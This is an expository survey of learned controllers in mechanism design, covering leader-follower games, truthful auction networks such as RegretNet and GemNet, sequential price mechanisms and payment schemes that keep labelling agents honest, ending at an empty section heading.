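# Learned controllers that govern other agents: guarantees, oversight and manipulation

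## What a learned controller is and how it differs from a hand-designed mechanism

A learned controller is a decision rule, found by training rather than written by a person, that sets the conditions under which other agents act. It may set a tax schedule, pay bonuses, post prices, divide a shared resource or recommend which agents should be linked. The agents it governs may be people or programs, and they have their own aims and respond to what it does. It is usually trained to improve a measure of the group's welfare, such as total payoff or a balance between total payoff and equality, though a seller may train one only to raise revenue.

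Recent examples differ in what they control. The planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) places a fixed number of facilities on a map each round, and its reward is how often simulated residents with different tastes visit them. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), the planner allocates a resource among players on a network. The same paper cites earlier systems that increased cooperation among people by changing their social connections.

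The older approach, which economists call mechanism design, is to write the rule by hand and prove how self-interested participants will behave under it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the field began in 1960 with Leonid Hurwicz, who defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A learned controller can be the same kind of mathematical object, a function from what agents report or do to what they get. It differs in how people arrived at the function, and therefore in what anyone can say about it before using it.

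### Leaders, followers and two loops of training

Game theorists model the situation as a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the others observe it and respond. A strategy is dominant for an agent if it is the best choice whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a weaker concept. It is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

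A leader can gain simply by committing first. Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives a small example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. If the leader plays its first action, it gets 2 when the follower plays its own first action and 4 when the follower plays its second. If the leader plays its second action, it gets 1 or 3 instead. The follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. When both move at once, the leader plays its first action, which is better by 1 whatever the follower does. The follower matches it, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits publicly to playing its first action just under half the time, the follower does better with its second action, and the leader gets almost 3.5 on average. This gain depends entirely on the follower seeing the commitment, which it may not be able to do if the leader is an unreadable controller.

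Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a leader. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. The standard methods assume a fixed environment, but a controller's environment consists largely of agents who are adapting to the controller. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design* that if both sides learn at similar speeds, the controller is always fitted to how the players used to behave, and training can become unstable. Two-level training addresses this by letting fresh players adapt to the current policy in an inner loop, while a slower outer loop improves the policy over many batches of players.

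The mathematics shows what the nesting buys. Write $\psi$ for the controller's parameters, $\phi^*(\psi)$ for the behaviour the followers settle into under them, and $u$ for the controller's payoff. The total effect of a small change in the policy is

$$\frac{du}{d\psi} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial \psi} + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\psi}\right)^{\mathsf T}\frac{\partial u}{\partial \phi}.$$

For a tax, the first term is the extra revenue a higher rate would raise if everyone worked as much as before. The second is the change in revenue from people working less. A program that ignores the second term sets taxes as if people won't respond to them.

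### A guarantee written by hand: the second-price auction

Two bidders submit sealed bids for one item. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ann and 7 to Ben. If both bid honestly, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while Ben pays and gains nothing.

Neither Ann nor Ben can do better by bidding differently. Ann pays 7 with any bid above 7, and with a bid below 7 she loses the item and her gain of 3. Ben still loses with any bid below 10, and with a bid above 10 he pays 10 for an item worth 7 to him.

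The same reasoning applies whatever the numbers. A bidder with value $v$ who faces a highest rival bid $r$ gets $v - r$ if she wins and zero if she loses, and her own bid determines only whether she wins. She wants to win exactly when $v$ exceeds $r$, and an honest bid achieves that. This holds however the rival behaves, whether honest, confused or spiteful. Garrido-Merchán describes separating what an agent influences from what it pays as the mechanism designer's central device. The proof covers only a single sale and one bidder deviating at a time, so it does not rule out two bidders agreeing in advance that one of them will bid nothing.

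A pricing policy trained on past bids can earn the most possible on its training records and still charge real buyers too little. Suppose a seller has records of two-bidder auctions in which the winner paid her own bid, and values were spread evenly between 0 and 100. Bidding one's full value in such an auction leaves no profit, and in equilibrium each bidder offers half her value, so the recorded bids run from 0 to 50. The seller now trains a policy to post a take-it-or-leave-it price to one new buyer at a time, and treats each recorded bid as the most that buyer would have paid. Training will settle on a price of 25, which sells half the time and averages 12.5 per recorded buyer, more than any other price would earn on those records. But real buyers' values go up to 100, so the trained price earns an average of 18.75 from them, while the best price, 50, would earn 25.

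In 1981, Roger Myerson derived by hand that 50 is the optimal minimum price for an auction with such values, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that this price does not depend on the number of bidders. The only evidence for the trained policy is its average score, which is perfectly accurate for the records but a poor guide to how the policy would perform with buyers who behave differently. Buyers who know that their bids will set the next price also have a reason to bid even lower, which they would not have under a fixed second-price rule.

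### Buying cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma

The auction governs what agents report, but many controllers try to change what agents do. The standard test case for these controllers is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

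Defecting gains 1 in either column. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

A controller can pay a bonus $b$ to each player who cooperates. Cooperating then yields $3 + b$ against a cooperator and $b$ against a defector, while defecting yields 4 and 1, so cooperation is dominant when $b$ is greater than 1. With a bonus of 1.1, the controller pays out 2.2 a round, and the players' joint payoff before bonuses rises from 2 to 6. The controller has to keep paying every round, because the players would again gain by defecting if the bonus stopped.

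A general theorem lies behind this arithmetic. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider an outside party that can promise payments but cannot fine anyone or change the rules of the game. They prove that the least it must spend to make a chosen combination of actions $z$ dominant is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big],$$

that is, the most each player could gain by departing from $z$ alone, added up over the players. In the dilemma above this comes to 1 + 1 = 2 per round. (The bonus has to exceed 1 only against a defector, and when both cooperate that case never arises.) It follows that the cost is zero exactly when the desired behaviour is already an equilibrium.

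In their example of a free intervention, two agents each pick a fast or a slow service provider. A lone user gets 6 from the fast one and 4 from the slow one, and sharing halves the payoff. The outside party promises the first agent 10 if both pick the fast provider, and promises the second agent 10 if both pick the slow one. Fast is now the dominant choice for the first agent and slow for the second, so they pick different providers and the outside party pays nothing. This works only if the agents believe the outside party will pay and the outside party can observe what they do. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) proved in *Game Implementation* that when the designer has a set of acceptable strategies in mind instead of a single target, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard even with two players, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

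A trained controller starts without a formula, so it has to learn by trying different incentives, and the effect of each can be measured only after the players adapt. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) trained a planner on a dilemma with these payoffs. The planner could reward or punish each player by up to 3 units. The players were simple learners who began by cooperating a quarter of the time. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten training runs, was 98.7% with the planner and 0.004% without it.

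The planner also learned to use punishment, which a bonus-only calculation leaves out. It began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing defection became cheaper because there was hardly any defection left to punish, and the payments fell towards zero. Mutual cooperation still depended on the planner. The rate of mutual cooperation was 0.48% when measured 4,000 episodes after the researchers switched the planner off. In the Stag Hunt, a related game in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, the rate stayed at 99.6%. That fits the zero-cost result of Monderer and Tennenholtz.

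The 98.7% comes from runs in which the planner had exact access to the players' expected payoffs. When it had to estimate them from sampled play, which is closer to real trial and error, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, and the average incentive per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. A person with the payoff table can calculate a bonus that works on any payoff-maximising player with two subtractions.

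### Four strengths of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. A scale of four steps sorts them, from strongest to weakest.

1. *Against every possible behaviour.* Each agent's best course is the same whatever the others do. The second-price auction belongs here, and so does the bonus of 1.1. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain why this is so robust: nobody needs to know how likely the others' preferences are, and an agent still has reason to be truthful when the others are not.

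2. *In every equilibrium.* The result holds wherever the agents settle, provided they settle at a point from which nobody gains by moving alone. Eric Maskin gave general conditions for this in 1977. A common weaker claim is that a good result is *an* equilibrium, and the gap can be wide. The double auction, in which buyer and seller both name a price, has infinitely many equilibria, whose welfare, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, ranges from the best attainable down to zero.

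3. *Against every agent that meets a learning condition.* The agents need not reach an equilibrium; they need only learn tolerably well. The usual condition is "no regret": over time, an agent's average result is at least as good as its best single fixed action would have given.

4. *On average over a sampled population.* The controller earned a certain score with the simulated agents, recorded bids or volunteers its developers tried it on. The 98.7% in the dilemma is a claim of this kind.

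Learning conditions are the least familiar of these, and a traffic example in Garrido-Merchán illustrates them. Drivers choose between a road with a fixed travel time of 1 and a road whose travel time equals the share of drivers using it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average travel time is 1. A planner would split the traffic evenly, for an average of 0.75. The average under selfish driving is therefore 4/3 of the optimum, and a theorem of Tim Roughgarden extends this bound to any group of no-regret learners, whether or not they converge. A toll on the second road equal to its travel time makes the total cost to each driver there twice the share of drivers using it, so the traffic splits evenly without further orders.

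The two middle steps of the scale overlap. Roughgarden's bound covers both equilibria and no-regret learners, so for games of that type the learning guarantee is broader. It ranks lower because it usually guarantees only a ratio to the optimum, averaged over time, whereas Maskin's conditions guarantee the optimum itself. A high rank does not make a rule good. A dictatorship, in which one pre-selected agent always gets its favourite outcome, ranks at the top because nobody can gain by lying to it.

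### Why anyone trains a controller

Dictatorship comes up because of a theorem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that with three or more possible outcomes, and no restriction on what people may prefer, a voting rule immune to misreporting must be dictatorial. Other impossibility results concern trade and public spending. Suppose a seller and a buyer each privately value an object somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best that any voluntary mechanism can do, by a result of Myerson and Satterthwaite, is to have them trade when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. Smaller gains go unrealised. For public projects, a family of payment rules known as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves does make honesty dominant and picks the efficient project, but the money it collects generally fails to match the cost. (Tacchetti and colleagues put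 this last limit down to Gibbard and Satterthwaite; the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Green and Laffont for it, which fits better, as the voting theorem concerns rules without payments.)

Conitzer and Sandholm proposed computing a new mechanism for each setting. The voting theorem excludes a rule that works for all preferences, but a designer working with a particular group needs only a rule that works for that group's preferences. This approach can get round impossibility results, applies where the classical assumptions about money fail, and may find better rules than the general-purpose ones. They showed that finding the best deterministic rule is NP-complete even with two agents, but that the problem can be solved by linear programming if the rule is allowed to randomise.

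The theorems still apply to learned controllers, however. In the trading example, the values already fill the whole range, so if the traders are rational and free to walk away, a trained controller faces the same limit as any other mechanism. It can do better only if the actual traders are a narrower group, do not play their best responses, or have no choice about taking part.

In other problems, no theorem rules out a solution, but the optimal rule is unknown. Myerson solved the revenue-maximising auction for one item. More than four decades later, there is still no analytical solution for two items and two bidders, according to *Differentiable Economics*, an overview of machine learning in economic design. Training can produce a rule without deriving it analytically. A neural network represents the rule and takes sampled valuations as inputs, and an optimiser adjusts the network to raise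 revenue while penalising any gain from lying. Some of the resulting auctions are exactly truthful, and others only approximately so.

Mechanisms are also hard to design by hand when they involve long sequences of decisions. A tax changes how much people work, which changes incomes and prices, and these affect the next year's tax. Closed-form theories of taxation typically cover one or two cycles of revenue. Reinforcement learning can cover many, as it did in training the AI Economist, a planner that sets income taxes in a simulated economy. People also often don't behave like the rational agents assumed in the proofs. Tacchetti and colleagues mention short-sighted reasoning and a preference for equal shares. A controller can learn both from data without anyone writing down a theory of them, and the Democratic AI project trained a planner on human play in this way.

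### What training costs

The same flexibility makes the rule hard to understand. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* notes that researchers often judge learned policies mainly by performance, while the principles behind them remain hard to interpret. Tacchetti and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of legitimacy, since people expect to understand the policies they live under. It is also a practical problem, because a leader benefits from commitment only if the followers can see it. A player who reads "1.1 for cooperating" can work out the best response at once, but a player paid by a learned controller has to infer the payments from experience, and so responds to what the controller did in the past.

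A trained rule also depends on the population it was trained on. Developers can rarely train with real people, so they build models of them, either by imitating recorded behaviour or by estimating what people want and assuming that they pursue it. Both can perform poorly outside the range of the data. Imitation in particular misses moments when a whole group switches from one pattern to another, as when enough people own telephones that everyone else gets one. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a general paradox: finding a good mechanism takes a good model of how people behave under it, and building that model takes data from people who are already living under the mechanism. Repeated rounds of data collection and retraining reduce the problem at some expense.

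Even if a controller has a high average score, a strategic agent may have found a way to exploit or disrupt it. Participants who know that their behaviour will feed the next round of training may also act to sway it. How much this matters depends on whether the rule keeps changing. A controller that its operators freeze after training is a fixed rule, however complicated, and outsiders can test it. A controller that keeps learning gives each agent a second motive, because the agent's behaviour now affects the terms it will face later. Incentives also become weaker when the rule may change, because they depend on agents trusting what they have been promised. The payer in Monderer and Tennenholtz, for example, can influence agents only because it reliably pays what it promises.

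Garrido-Merchán lists learned mechanisms under "No exact guarantee" in a table of mechanisms. That is too sweeping for auctions, where some learned rules are exactly truthful, but it is a reasonable default for controllers that act over many rounds. Tacchetti and colleagues described the field in 2025 as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, forecasts that automated design will move from approximate truthfulness to verifiable guarantees. For mechanisms that unfold over time, which include most controllers that set taxes or allocate resources, it forecasts no general conditions for truthfulness until after 2030, and it rates that forecast "Low".

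## Theory: guarantees built into the form of the learned rule

A learned rule can have a guarantee as strong as the second-price auction's if the proof depends only on the rule's form, not on the parameter values set in training. Researchers have taken this idea furthest in auctions of several items, which Myerson's single-item solution does not cover. The seller wants as much revenue as possible from a truthful rule, meaning one where no bidder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Training can raise revenue by trial and error, but truthfulness is harder to achieve because it must hold for every possible bid, including bids that never come up in training.

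### Penalising lies during training

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, built RegretNet, a pair of neural networks that take all the bids as input. One network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, and the seller keeps the item with any remaining probability. The other outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value she reported for her expected allocation. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of her allocation, whatever the networks' weights. The design does not guarantee that honest bidding is in her interest, so training has to produce that property.

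Write $v_i$ for bidder $i$'s true values, $v_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i^w(v_i; b)$ for her gain when the bids are $b$ and the networks have weights $w$. Her incentive regret, averaged over the values that bidders may have, is

$$rgt_i(w) = \mathbf{E}_v\Big[\max_{v_i'} u_i^w\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big) - u_i^w\big(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

The difference inside the brackets cannot be negative, since honesty is one of the reports she can choose. If the average is zero over a distribution that covers every possible set of values, the rule is truthful. Training tries to minimise

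$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i p_i^w(v^{(\ell)}) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\widehat{rgt}_i(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \widehat{rgt}_i(w)\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the negative of the average revenue over $L$ sampled auctions, and the hats mark regret estimated on that sample. At intervals the program raises each $\lambda_i$ in proportion to the remaining regret, so revenue dominates early in training and truthfulness later. The developers choose the starting weights and how fast the penalty grows. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) points out that these settings control the trade-off between revenue and regret.

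In one of the simplest cases, a single bidder's value for each of two items is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. RegretNet earned 0.554 per auction with a measured regret below 0.001, while the most that any truthful rule can earn is 0.550. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the remaining regret, although with 10,000 test cases chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The method also handles auctions that are impractical for older methods. With two bidders and three items, the linear programming approach of Conitzer and Sandholm took 69 hours even with values rounded to five levels, while RegretNet took about nine hours. The largest auction tested had five bidders and ten items.

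The measured regret is still only an estimate. To find a bidder's best lie, the program starts from a false bid and adjusts it step by step in whatever direction increases her gain (gradient ascent). The search can stop at a lie that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, so for the auctions sampled the measured regret may be too low but not too high. In their final tests, Dütting and colleagues ran 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, which makes missing the best lie less likely but still possible. The figure is also an average, so a regret of 0.001 could mean that one bidder in a hundred can gain 0.1.

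Dütting and colleagues proved that, if the training sample is large enough, average regret on new bidders will with high probability be close to average regret on the sample. But they assume that the new bidders come from the same distribution as those in the sample, and that someone has found the best lie in each sampled auction, which gradient ascent does not ensure.

Under an approximately truthful rule, a bidder with better software may find profitable lies that others miss. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) recalls a similar problem in Boston, where some parents gamed the school assignment system by misreporting their preferences and others did not. A truthful system replaced it on grounds of fairness. Average regret is also calculated on the assumption that rivals bid honestly. If many bidders start to lie, the bids no longer follow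 the distribution used to calculate the average, and the figure no longer applies. Under an exactly truthful rule, a bidder gains nothing by lying, whatever the others bid.

### Certifying a trained network

Curry and colleagues replaced the search for a profitable false bid with a calculation that finds the best possible bid. They rebuilt RegretNet from piecewise-linear parts. The basic part is a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A 0-or-1 variable can record which case applies to each unit, so the whole network can be written as the linear equations and inequalities of an integer program. For a given set of bidders' values, a solver can find the bid that maximises one bidder's gain and prove that no other bid does better. Subtracting what she would gain by bidding honestly gives her exact regret for those values.

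The payment rule complicates certification because it multiplies a fraction by a reported value, and a product of two variables is not linear. One solution is to use a slower solver that can handle products. The other is to let the network output payments directly and penalise overcharging during training. The second approach trained unstably, so Curry and colleagues first trained an ordinary RegretNet and then trained the simpler network to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation. The simpler network is faster to certify, but it loses RegretNet's built-in guarantee that no bidder is charged more than her allocation is worth. It overcharged a bidder in about 5% of the sampled cases, though by tiny amounts.

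The certificates showed that gradient ascent had been missing profitable lies. Curry and colleagues certified auctions with one or two bidders and two items, with values between 0 and 1. The regret found by gradient ascent averaged between 53% and 84% of the certified regret, depending on the network. These ratios are approximate because they measured the two on different random samples. In one network for two bidders, estimated regret was 0.006 and certified regret was 0.011. Certified regret was small for most sets of values, but for a few, a bidder could gain about 0.1 by lying, when the most she could gain from the auction was 2.

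Each certificate covers one bidder at one set of values, so a thousand certificates leave the values in between unchecked. They remove the doubt about whether the search found the best lie, but the average over bidders still comes from a sample. The calculation also slows as the number of items grows, because each item adds a dimension to the space of bids that the solver must cover. Extra bidders slow it less, because the others' bids stay fixed. A certificate took 5 seconds on average with three bidders and two items, and 161 seconds with two bidders and three items. At 161 seconds each, checking one bidder at 10,000 sets of values would take nearly 19 days on one machine. The largest auction that Curry and colleagues tried had three bidders and three items.

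### Menus that a bidder's own bid cannot change

The second-price auction can be described as a menu. If Ben bids 7, Ann's menu has two lines: nothing for 0, or the item for 7. Her bid selects one of the lines but doesn't change what they offer.

RochetNet, another network from Dütting and colleagues, learns such a menu for a single bidder and several items. Suppose item A costs 0.6, item B costs 0.6 and the pair costs 0.9. A bidder who values A at 0.7 and B at 0.5 would gain 0.1 from A, lose 0.1 on B and gain 0.3 from the pair, so if she reports honestly, the rule gives her the pair. Lying could only get her a different option from the same menu, and she already has the best one for her. This holds for any prices, so training can set them purely to raise revenue, without a penalty for regret. Even if the menu is badly trained, the bidder has no incentive to lie.

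With several bidders, one bidder's menu may depend on the others' bids, as Ann's does on Ben's. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) extends the idea to this case. It builds on Peter Hammond's 1979 theorem that every truthful auction is equivalent to giving each bidder her favourite line from a menu that her own bid does not affect. Restricting the search to such menus therefore excludes no truthful rule. Conversely, a set of these menus defines a truthful auction if the bidders' favourite lines, taken together, never require more of an item than there is, a condition Wang and colleagues call menu compatibility.

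Suppose a painting and a frame are for sale, and Ann's best menu option is the painting. Ben values the painting at 5 and the frame at 4. His menu offers the frame for 2, which would gain him 2, and both items for 6, which would gain him 3. He picks both, so the painting is sold twice. Scaling back everyone's share of an oversold item would destroy truthfulness. Ben's bid helps determine Ann's menu, which affects what she picks and therefore how much the auctioneer takes away from him, so he may gain by misreporting. Raising the price of Ben's pair above 7 avoids this, because his best option is then the frame alone, which is available.

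GemNet applies this repair systematically after training. Each bidder has a network that takes only the others' bids as input and outputs a menu, usually of 300 lines, one of which is always "nothing for 0". Training rewards revenue and penalises overselling, but a small rate of conflicts remains. A second program then lays a grid over the possible values. At each grid point for Ann's bid, it looks for the smallest total change in Ben's prices that makes him prefer an available line to every unavailable one. The same change must work for all of Ben's grid values, because his menu must not depend on his bid. A solution always exists, since in the worst case the program can raise prices until Ben prefers to buy nothing.

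Real bids fall between grid points, so the program requires the available line to win by a safety margin. Wang and colleagues constrain the networks during training so that a small change in bids can change a menu only slightly, and they set the margin above the largest change possible between a bid and its nearest grid point. As printed, the margin appears slightly too small for bidders who can buy three or more items. The proof assumes that a bundle's value can shift only as far as a single item's, but the value of three items can shift three times as far. A larger margin would fix this but make the price changes somewhat larger. The flaw could cause overselling, but it could not let bidders gain by lying.

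Using the grid directly in an auction with two bidders and two items would require 10,000 integer programs of about 9,800 seconds each, or roughly three years of computing. Most of the trained menus were already compatible or nearly so, which let Wang and colleagues cut the work to 3,527 programs of about a second each, or roughly an hour. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with bidders and items.

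Another family of learned auctions has been exactly truthful from the start. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) objects that RegretNet's regret can only be measured empirically. It instead trains rules that choose the allocation with the highest weighted total value and charge each bidder for the value the others lose because she takes part. Training sets the weights and adds bonuses for particular allocations. These rules are truthful whatever the weights, but many truthful auctions do not have this form, and the best one may be among those excluded. The table compares AMenuNet, an auction of this kind, with the others when bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1. The baseline sells each item separately by Myerson's rule. All figures come from Wang and colleagues.

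| Bidders, items | Item by item | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet (estimated regret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 (0.0005) |
| 2, 5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 (0.0015) |
| 3, 3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 (0.0018) |
| 3, 5 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 (0.0110) |

The RegretNet column gives the better result from RegretNet and a later variant. Wang and colleagues give different figures for GemNet's revenue in their text, 0.898 for the first row and 1.655 for the third, but these don't change the ranking. In the first three rows, exact truthfulness costs the seller from almost nothing to about 5% of revenue. Dütting and colleagues reported 0.878 for RegretNet in the first setting, the same as GemNet's figure in the table. The last row is odd because GemNet's revenue per item rises from 0.56 with three items to 0.62 with five, while AMenuNet's hardly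 changes. An independent run would be welcome.

A stronger test uses an auction whose best truthful rule is known. Andrew Yao solved the case of two items and several bidders whose value for each item is one of two numbers. In one such auction, a truthful rule can earn at most 12.740. GemNet earned 12.708 before its price adjustment and 12.740 after it, while RegretNet earned 12.805 with an estimated regret of 0.0095. According to Wang and colleagues, no known general method converts a RegretNet auction into an exactly truthful one. Existing conversions guarantee only that honesty is best on average if the other bidders are honest too.

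### Learning inside a safe family

A controller can also offer menus to one agent at a time. In a sequential price mechanism, it chooses an agent, posts a price for each remaining item, lets her buy what she likes, then moves on to another. Brero, Eden and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, 2020) trained a controller to choose both the order of the agents and the prices, based on what earlier agents had bought.

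An agent in a sequential price mechanism gains nothing by acting strategically. She sees the prices before she acts, she acts only once, and her purchase affects only what later agents face, so her best choice is to buy whatever gives her the most value net of price. She can see this by comparing the options in front of her, without having to trust a proof as bidders in a second-price auction must. Economists call this property strong obvious strategyproofness, and Brero and colleagues cite a theorem that sequential price mechanisms are essentially the only ones that have it.

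The guarantee requires the controller to visit each agent only once and honour the posted prices, and each agent to care only about her own purchases and payments. An income-tax planner fails the first condition because it deals with the same workers every year. When the conditions hold, the controller also doesn't need the two-level training that most controllers do, because a rational agent's response to any price is already known.

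A small example shows why learning is useful here. Two agents are offered a single item in turn. Each values it at 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the aim is to give it to whoever values it most. If the price is 0 for both, the first agent always takes the item, for an average value of 2. If the price is 2 for both, the item goes unsold when both values are low, and the average is 2.25. Charging the first agent 2 and the second 0 achieves 2.5, the best possible average. With two items and three such agents, the second agent's price has to depend on whether the first bought. If she did, one item remains for two agents and the price should stay at 2. If she did not, both remaining agents can have an item and the price should drop to 0.

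Brero and colleagues tested the method with up to 30 agents and 30 items. With 20 agents, five identical items and correlated values, a controller that could use the history of prices and purchases did substantially better than the best fixed prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the benefit is greatest when values are correlated, because each purchase then gives information about the agents still to come. The learning curves average the best three of six training runs, so a typical run may do worse. A poor run would still give agents no reason to lie, because truthfulness is guaranteed however the agents behave. The evidence that the controllers perform well is an average over simulated agents.

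### Staying truthful while learning

All of these rules are fixed before anyone uses them. A controller that must learn from the agents it pays has a further problem, because their lies corrupt its data. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a setting without an auction. Someone pays $N$ agents to label a long series of $T$ images and usually cannot check the labels. Looking at an image takes effort, and an agent can guess or lie instead.

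The controller can pay agents for agreeing with each other. Suppose half the images are of cats and half of tigers, looking costs 0.1, and two agents each see correctly 90% of the time. They then see the same animal 82% of the time. Each gets 1 if their reports match and loses 1 if they don't. If the other agent is honest, an agent who looks and reports honestly earns 0.54 on average after the cost of looking. An agent who guesses without looking earns 0, and one who looks and reports the opposite animal loses 0.74. A stake of 5/32 instead of 1 would just cover the cost of looking. But if the agents' true accuracy were 80%, the smaller stake would earn an honest agent only about 0.056 before that cost, so she would stop looking. The larger stake would still cover the cost, so paying more than the minimum protects the controller if it overestimates the agents' accuracy.

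Han and colleagues' algorithm, DRAM, spends less on guarding against errors in its estimates as it learns. At first, an outside expert supplies the true labels for a series of images, and DRAM pays agents for matching them. It then works in periods, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each period, it re-estimates how the agents' reports are correlated, calculates how far off that estimate could be, and sets payments that keep honesty worthwhile for any error within that range.

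With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, honest work is best for every agent in every round, and the learning regret, here the total paid beyond the agents' effort costs, is at most of order

$$N\sqrt{T}\,\log\!\big(N\log T/\varepsilon\big).$$

Thus, when the number of images grows a hundredfold, overpayment grows only a little more than tenfold. Han and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. For $\varepsilon$ below a quarter, any scheme that keeps agents honest with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ must overpay by at least order $N\sqrt{T}$ in some population. The proof uses two populations that are too similar to tell apart from the available data. Payments that are nearly the cheapest possible for one population either fail to keep agents in the other honest or overpay them.

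This guarantee is considerably weaker than that of a menu. Honesty is an agent's best choice only if the others are honest, her accuracy stays roughly constant, she is indifferent to risk, and she ignores how her current report will affect later payments. In the example with a stake of 1, two agents who both report "cat" every time would earn 1 each without looking at anything, more than the 0.54 each earns by honest work. In 1,000 simulated runs of a million rounds each, Han and colleagues found no case in which a lone agent would have gained by deviating. They programmed the agents to be honest and calculated what a deviation would have earned, so the runs confirm the theorem's arithmetic but do not test how people would behave. The expert-labelled stretch took up about a tenth of each run.

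### What a proof of truthfulness leaves out

Like the proof for the second-price auction, these proofs don't rule out agreements between agents. Suppose the sequential mechanism has two items and three agents, and the first two agents each value an item at 3. If both act honestly, each buys at a price of 2, and their combined gain is 2. If the first agent declines, the price drops to 0 and the second agent gains 3, which the two can share. If the third agent values an item at 1, the agreement gives her an item that the first agent valued at 3.

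Learning programs may be able to collude without an agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an experiment in which independent pricing programs learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any program that undercut them. The experiment involved a market of sellers rather than a learned auction, but the proofs for menus and posted prices don't rule out similar behavior by bidding programs.

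The effect of a wrong model of what bidders want depends on the rule. If RochetNet's designers misjudge how values are distributed, the menu earns less but stays truthful. With RegretNet, the measured regret may also be wrong. Any of these rules can fail if the bid format cannot express what bidders want. In many of these auctions, bidders report a value for each item and the rule adds the values up, so a bidder who wants a pair of shoes but has no use for one shoe cannot report her preferences honestly. Many menu lines are also lotteries, and the rule picks a line for each bidder as if she cared only about her average payoff. A bidder who dislikes risk might misreport to get a safer line, though she would not need to if she could see the menu and choose for herself.

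The proofs also treat each auction as the only one. If the operator will later retrain its pricing rule on a bidder's bids, she still has a motive to use those bids to influence future prices.

Finally, a truthful rule can still produce bad outcomes for the participants. Myerson's rule maximizes revenue, so it sets a minimum price of 50 when two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 100. The item then goes unsold a quarter of the time, although both bidders would usually have some use for it. Brero and colleagues trained sequential prices for revenue, for total value and for the welfare of the worst-off agent. The resulting controllers are all equally truthful, but they could give the items to different agents in the same group.

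## Theory: guarantees about where learning agents end up

Two hunters choose each day between hunting stag and hunting hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 3. A hare hunter gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The first is better for both, but a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag with probability $p$ gets an average of $3p$ from stag and 2 from hare, so stag is better only if $p$ is above 2/3. Two simple learners who start at even odds will drift towards hare and stay there.

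Suppose a controller promises 2.5 to anyone who hunts stag alone. One hunter's payoffs become:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3 | 0 + 2.5 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 2 |

Stag is now better by 1 in the first column and by 0.5 in the second, so it is dominant. While the hunters are still learning, the promise costs 0.625 per hunter per day if each hunts stag half the time, and about 0.025 if each hunts stag 99% of the time. Once both always hunt stag, it costs nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payments cannot fall to zero in this way because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there.

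The bonus makes stag the best choice, but predicting that the hunters will choose it requires an assumption about how they learn. Suppose that after $T$ days each hunter's total learning regret, counting bonuses, is at most $\sqrt{T}$, a typical figure for standard algorithms. A hunter earns at least 0.5 less on each day it hunts hare than it would have earned hunting stag, so neither hunts hare on more than $2\sqrt{T}$ days. A hunter collects the bonus only on days when the other hunts hare, so each collects at most $5\sqrt{T}$ in total. Over a million days, each hunter hunts hare on at most 2,000 days and collects an average bonus of at most 0.005 a day. These limits hold for any learning method that meets the regret bound.

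### The steering theorem

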